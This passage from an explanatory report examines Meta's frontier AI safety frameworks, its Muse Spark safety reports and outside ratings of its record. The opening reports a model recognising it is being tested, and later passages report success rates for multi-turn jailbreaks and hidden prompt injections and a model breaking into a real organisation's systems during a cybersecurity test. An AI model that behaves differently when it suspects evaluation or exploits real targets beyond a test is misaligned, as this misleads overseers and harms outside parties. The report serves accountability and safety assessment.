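Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. A model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In its own follow-up, Meta found that the model voiced this suspicion in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks and 2 per cent from internal ones. The awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. Meta concedes that behavioural tests cannot rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

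The company was open about several other weaknesses:

- Attackers who adapted over several turns obtained prohibited answers 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.
- Malicious instructions hidden in material the model was reading succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time in one test, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Meta argued that this mattered less because its assistant could not yet act through users' connected tools.
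- Meta did not fully assess whether the model could help skilled groups develop new biological weapons, leaving this to future deployments.
- It did not test what an attacker could do by retraining the model, because users had no access to the weights.

The last two omissions are defensible for a closed assistant, but because of them the moderate rating does not apply to an open release.

### Did reports follow for later models?

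Meta published a further report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on 3 June. The company concluded that the new version might amplify existing capabilities but posed no new kinds of risk, and that the existing safeguards were adequate.

Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger step because outside developers could now build agents with it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day of the release. The model's Cybench score had risen to 93 per cent. Before safeguards, Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity, and the chemical and biological rating stayed high. After safeguards, Meta rated all three areas moderate or lower. It had corrected some of the earlier faults, cutting the Agentic Misalignment score from 47.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes the model as operating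 "within safe margins" in every risk area but doesn't mention the ratings before safeguards.

| Release in 2026 | Access at launch | Safety document | Chemical and biological rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Closed | Full report dated 28 April | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | Closed, with developer access | Full report the same day | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
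| Muse Glimmer, 10 August | Open weights | Model card | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Closed, with developer access | Model card, with a full report promised "soon" | High not ruled out before safeguards, moderate or lower after |

A month after the 1.1 report, Meta disclosed that the model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Irregular, the firm running the test, had failed to block internet access and the model had exploited a vulnerability in a real target. She asked for a timeline, complete transcripts and an account of who can approve testing with reduced safeguards, all by 7 September.

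The breach supports Meta's refusal to rule out a high cyber rating. It does not disprove the lower rating for loss of control, because Meta had based that rating on a model's ability to undermine evaluations and monitoring. But it shows the risk of setting no threshold for containment. It also tests the framework's reporting rules, since Meta gives involvement in a major incident as an example of when it would update a preparedness report.

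Meta offered Muse Wonder to developers immediately, before publishing its full safety report. The announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), linked to a model card that covered all three risk areas, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, but Meta said a full report with additional safety evaluations would follow. This may satisfy the framework's loose wording, but it is a step back from July, when Meta released a model and its full report together.

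### From open weights to closed models and back

Meta did not say that its thresholds required it to release Muse Spark as a closed model. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. But when Meta announced the 2026 framework, it said the same standards applied to open and closed models, and it gave no safety reason for keeping Muse Spark's weights private.

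Several of the safeguards that lowered Muse Spark's risk level to moderate run on Meta's servers and would not cover a downloaded copy, so Meta could not have justified an open release under its own framework on the evidence it published.

In August 2026, Meta partly returned to open weights. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company released Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run on a laptop, alongside an essay by Zuckerberg arguing for American open models. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, which made it a fairly easy case for open release under the framework.

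Muse Spark 1.2 is a harder case. Meta launched it with closed weights and promised five days later to open them, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) put the timing at "the next few weeks". Version 1.1 had been high-risk before safeguards. For an open release, the 2026 framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model. It also calls for an updated report when a model moves from closed to open access. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as version 1.1, Meta would have to show that its risk stays moderate even after someone tries to remove its refusals. Patience also reported plans for an independent board structure to govern releases, which could give outsiders a larger role than either framework did.

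### The legal duties that now overlap

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of the voluntary promise enforceable. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Several additions to Meta's 2026 framework resemble the law's provisions, including the 10²⁶ computing threshold, the summaries of internal risks for authorities and the confidential reporting channel for employees. But Meta still writes the rules it must follow, and the law gives it a reason to avoid precise promises, because a regulator could more easily prove that Meta had skipped a numerical test than that it had failed to publish a report "in a timely manner".

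In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's final code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign the code. Meta has since published a summary of Muse Spark's training data, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a type of document that the Act requires. Meta must also show, without relying on the code, that it meets the Act's separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

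## How have outside assessors judged Meta's record?

Assessors disagree about Meta's record partly because they disagree about what it promised. Those who ask only whether it published a framework say it did what it promised, while the one group that checked Meta against the whole Seoul text in February 2025 said it did not. Two broader assessments place Meta fourth among its peers and give it low marks.

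### Publishing a framework or fulfilling every component

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Meta among twelve companies with a published policy. It separately lists companies that accepted the Seoul commitments but have not yet published one. METR does not grade the policies, but others have treated publishing one as fulfilling the commitment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as failing to honour their commitment, which is the number left after subtracting METR's twelve. The Center for AI Policy, despite its criticisms, also thought Meta "should be commended for fulfilling their commitments".

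The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories. Announcing the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, it said that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The announcement did not include Meta's grade or any criticism specific to Meta, but the Midas Project said that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company.

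Naming Meta alongside Mistral AI makes Meta's record look worse than it was, because Mistral had published no framework. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the tracker's results differently, into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. Six of the original signatories are missing from METR's list (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai). These are probably the six that fell short, which would put Meta among the four that partly complied. "Fully met" is a generous description of the top group, because the Midas Project found vague thresholds everywhere.

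The Midas Project's test is closer to the Seoul text, in which publishing a framework is only one of several duties. For example, Meta's 2025 framework assigned no specific roles, although doing so is one of the commitments in paragraph VI. But because the test requires every component, a company that omits one is judged much the same as a company that omits five. The assessment also came too early to show much about Meta's conduct, because Meta had published its framework only 16 days before and did not release Llama 4 until April. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and described the tracker as one opinionated take.

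### SaferAI's study of the 2025 framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents much more closely. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Its six authors compared the twelve published frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only the frameworks, not model cards, research papers or other material. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, when a framework does not mention the practice, to 100 per cent, when it describes an exemplary version. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may".

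Meta scored 21 per cent, placing it fourth behind Anthropic (34), OpenAI (33) and G42 (24), and just ahead of Google DeepMind (20). The median was 18. The standard was deliberately demanding, so low scores were to be expected. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve companies would score only 54 per cent, or 51 according to the paper's abstract.

| Dimension | Meta | Median | Highest score |
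|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Meta did best on describing how a catastrophe might happen. It led all twelve companies on risk modelling, with 41 per cent to xAI's 31 per cent, because it works with experts on threat scenarios and publishes at least one for each outcome. It also scored highest, at 75 per cent, for describing the outcomes it considers unacceptable. Its plans to add newly discovered risks to its assessments also earned 75 per cent, while ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on that measure. However, Stelling and colleagues warned that this process begins only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it could miss weaker capabilities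 that still do harm.

Meta scored lower on the criteria for what it would do about a risk. It scored 75 per cent for saying how tightly it would restrict access to a model at each risk level, but only 10 per cent for the security measures themselves. It also scored 10 per cent for the standard its safeguards must meet, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". It scored zero for internal audit and 10 per cent for external audit. The assessors listed a lack of third-party involvement "across all activities" as one of its weaknesses.

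They were more positive about Meta's promise to stop development. They called Meta the only company with a clear commitment to halt until it had sufficient controls and a clear process for deciding when to halt. Meta still scored 50 per cent on this criterion, tied for first with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Their reservation was that the promise applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it depended on what other tools could already do.

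The study's scores are a better guide than its summary, which makes two comments on Meta that are hard to reconcile with the evidence. The study places Meta among the bottom three companies for governance, but Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere all score lower in its own table. It also praises Meta's risk thresholds as "more clearly quantitatively defined" than those of its peers, although Meta's 2025 framework put no number on "significant" uplift.

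These findings cover the 2025 framework, because the authors finished their assessment before Meta replaced it in April 2026. The new version would probably score higher for covering loss of control and for naming a Director of Alignment and Risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, for which the authors suggested a minimum refusal rate as an example. Meta's 2026 framework sets such rates for dangerous biology requests. The new version might lose marks because it no longer says outright that Meta would "stop development".

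A higher score would not necessarily mean better protection. Stelling and colleagues caution that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was well designed. Meta's lenient 40 per cent target for requests that use common tricks would earn credit simply because it is a number. The method also cannot detect whether a company ignores its own framework. They cite xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

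### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they publish. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The evidence included model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, which Meta answered. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the reviewers could consider the 2026 framework and Meta's first report on Muse Spark, but not Muse Spark 1.1, its break-in during a cybersecurity test, or Meta's return to open weights.

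Meta received a D+, scoring 1.32 out of 4.3. It came fourth, behind Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01).

Meta received an F in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. That edition used 42 indicators and came out in December 2024, before Meta had published a framework. Meta's grade rose to a D in the summer 2025 edition and stayed there in the winter 2025 edition.

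| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Rank | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D+ |

Meta rose from sixth to fourth, overtaking Z.ai and xAI, which dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta's new score would have put it fourth even if both companies had kept their winter scores. It improved in four domains, but its grade for current harms fell. This edition added two indicators to that domain, covering how companies respond to major incidents and military use of their AI. The reviewers raised military use as a new concern and named Meta among four companies that had gradually abandoned earlier bans on it.

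Meta and five other companies received an F for existential safety, and no company scored above a D+. This domain covers a company's strategy for preventing extreme harm from advanced AI, its internal controls and its support for safety research. The institute describes Meta's new provisions on loss of control, and measures at three other companies, as constructive attempts, but reports that panelists judged such efforts "entirely inadequate".

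The institute credits Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies and models risks, and with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to catastrophe. It recommends that Meta set up audits of its framework and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. SaferAI's method leaves out this kind of evidence.

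The institute also wants Meta to make its thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered". The 2026 framework has three tiers and several numerical tests, but the recommendation still makes sense for loss of control, where Meta has set no threshold for a model that escapes, and for chemical and biological risks, where it offers some of its figures only as examples.

The overall grade is a poor measure of whether Meta kept its summit promises. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are one of the 37 indicators. Another is the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign but had never promised at Seoul to accept. The "current harms" category also includes user privacy and watermarking, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

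### Has Meta weakened its promise to pause?

The index's most serious charge is that Meta and the three companies ranked above it have "weakened or voided" their promises to stop work unilaterally when a model nears a danger line. It adds that some did so by making a pause depend on their competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

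In its summary, the institute makes the charge against all four companies together and does not explain what Meta changed. In its recommendations, it asks Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but makes no similar request of Meta or OpenAI.

Meta's two frameworks support "weakened" better than "voided". The 2025 version explicitly stated a promise to stop development that the 2026 version only implies, but the 2026 version covers more models during development.

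The point about competitors fits Meta badly, since the 2026 revision made its ratings depend less on what rivals had released.

### Why the rankings differ

Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. But AI Lab Watch, a rating project run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, and the institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because they assessed only written commitments. The other two assessments also give credit for things like safety research and model cards. Meta's framework was more explicit about risk modelling and about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

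This explains much of the gap with AI Lab Watch, but it can't explain all of it. The institute grades safety frameworks separately, and it gave both Meta and Google DeepMind a D+ in summer 2025 before putting Google DeepMind ahead in the next two editions. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime. Stelling and colleagues marked the revision down because it defined thresholds less precisely and gave the company more discretion. In its 2026 edition, the institute praised the updated framework for covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Stelling and colleagues gave more weight to firm wording, while the institute gave more to the range of risks covered. Meta's 2025 framework was stronger on wording than on range.

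Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study means little. Scores in the middle of the study's scale move in steps of 25 points, and the authors admit that reasonable evaluators might disagree about which step applies. Two or three such disagreements on criteria of average weight would be enough to put Google DeepMind ahead. Meta scored only three points above the median, so its position near the middle of the industry is more certain than its exact rank.

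The assessors also have their own views and interests. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index includes indicators for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute organised and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The index's reviewers include Stuart Russell, who had warned before Bletchley that people might not survive building something cleverer than themselves. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, one of the three companies that scored above Meta. Its criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, who had also criticised the Paris summit for ignoring the companies' promises. Stein-Perlman had argued that Meta could avoid ever having to stop development.

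These connections are a reason to check the reasoning rather than dismiss the scores. SaferAI makes this fairly easy by publishing a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores. The institute publishes its evidence, but each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven thought Meta deserved about a D+ or were sharply divided.

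Open release complicates the comparison further. One of the institute's indicators measures how well companies protect their safeguards against fine-tuning (further training), which Meta can no longer control once it has published a model's weights. As with the ratings before Bletchley, Meta may lose marks for releasing weights at all, even if it does so carefully. SaferAI's method has the opposite weakness, since a framework can score the same whether the company keeps its models on its own servers or lets anyone download them.

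The two larger assessments used different methods but agree about outside checks. SaferAI found almost no role for third parties in Meta's 2025 framework, and the institute was still asking for audits after Meta rewrote the framework.

Meta scored at least 60 per cent in a separate study of the voluntary White House Commitments of 2023, better than its marks on the Seoul promises. The two results are consistent because the White House pledges did not require companies to set risk thresholds or publish a framework.
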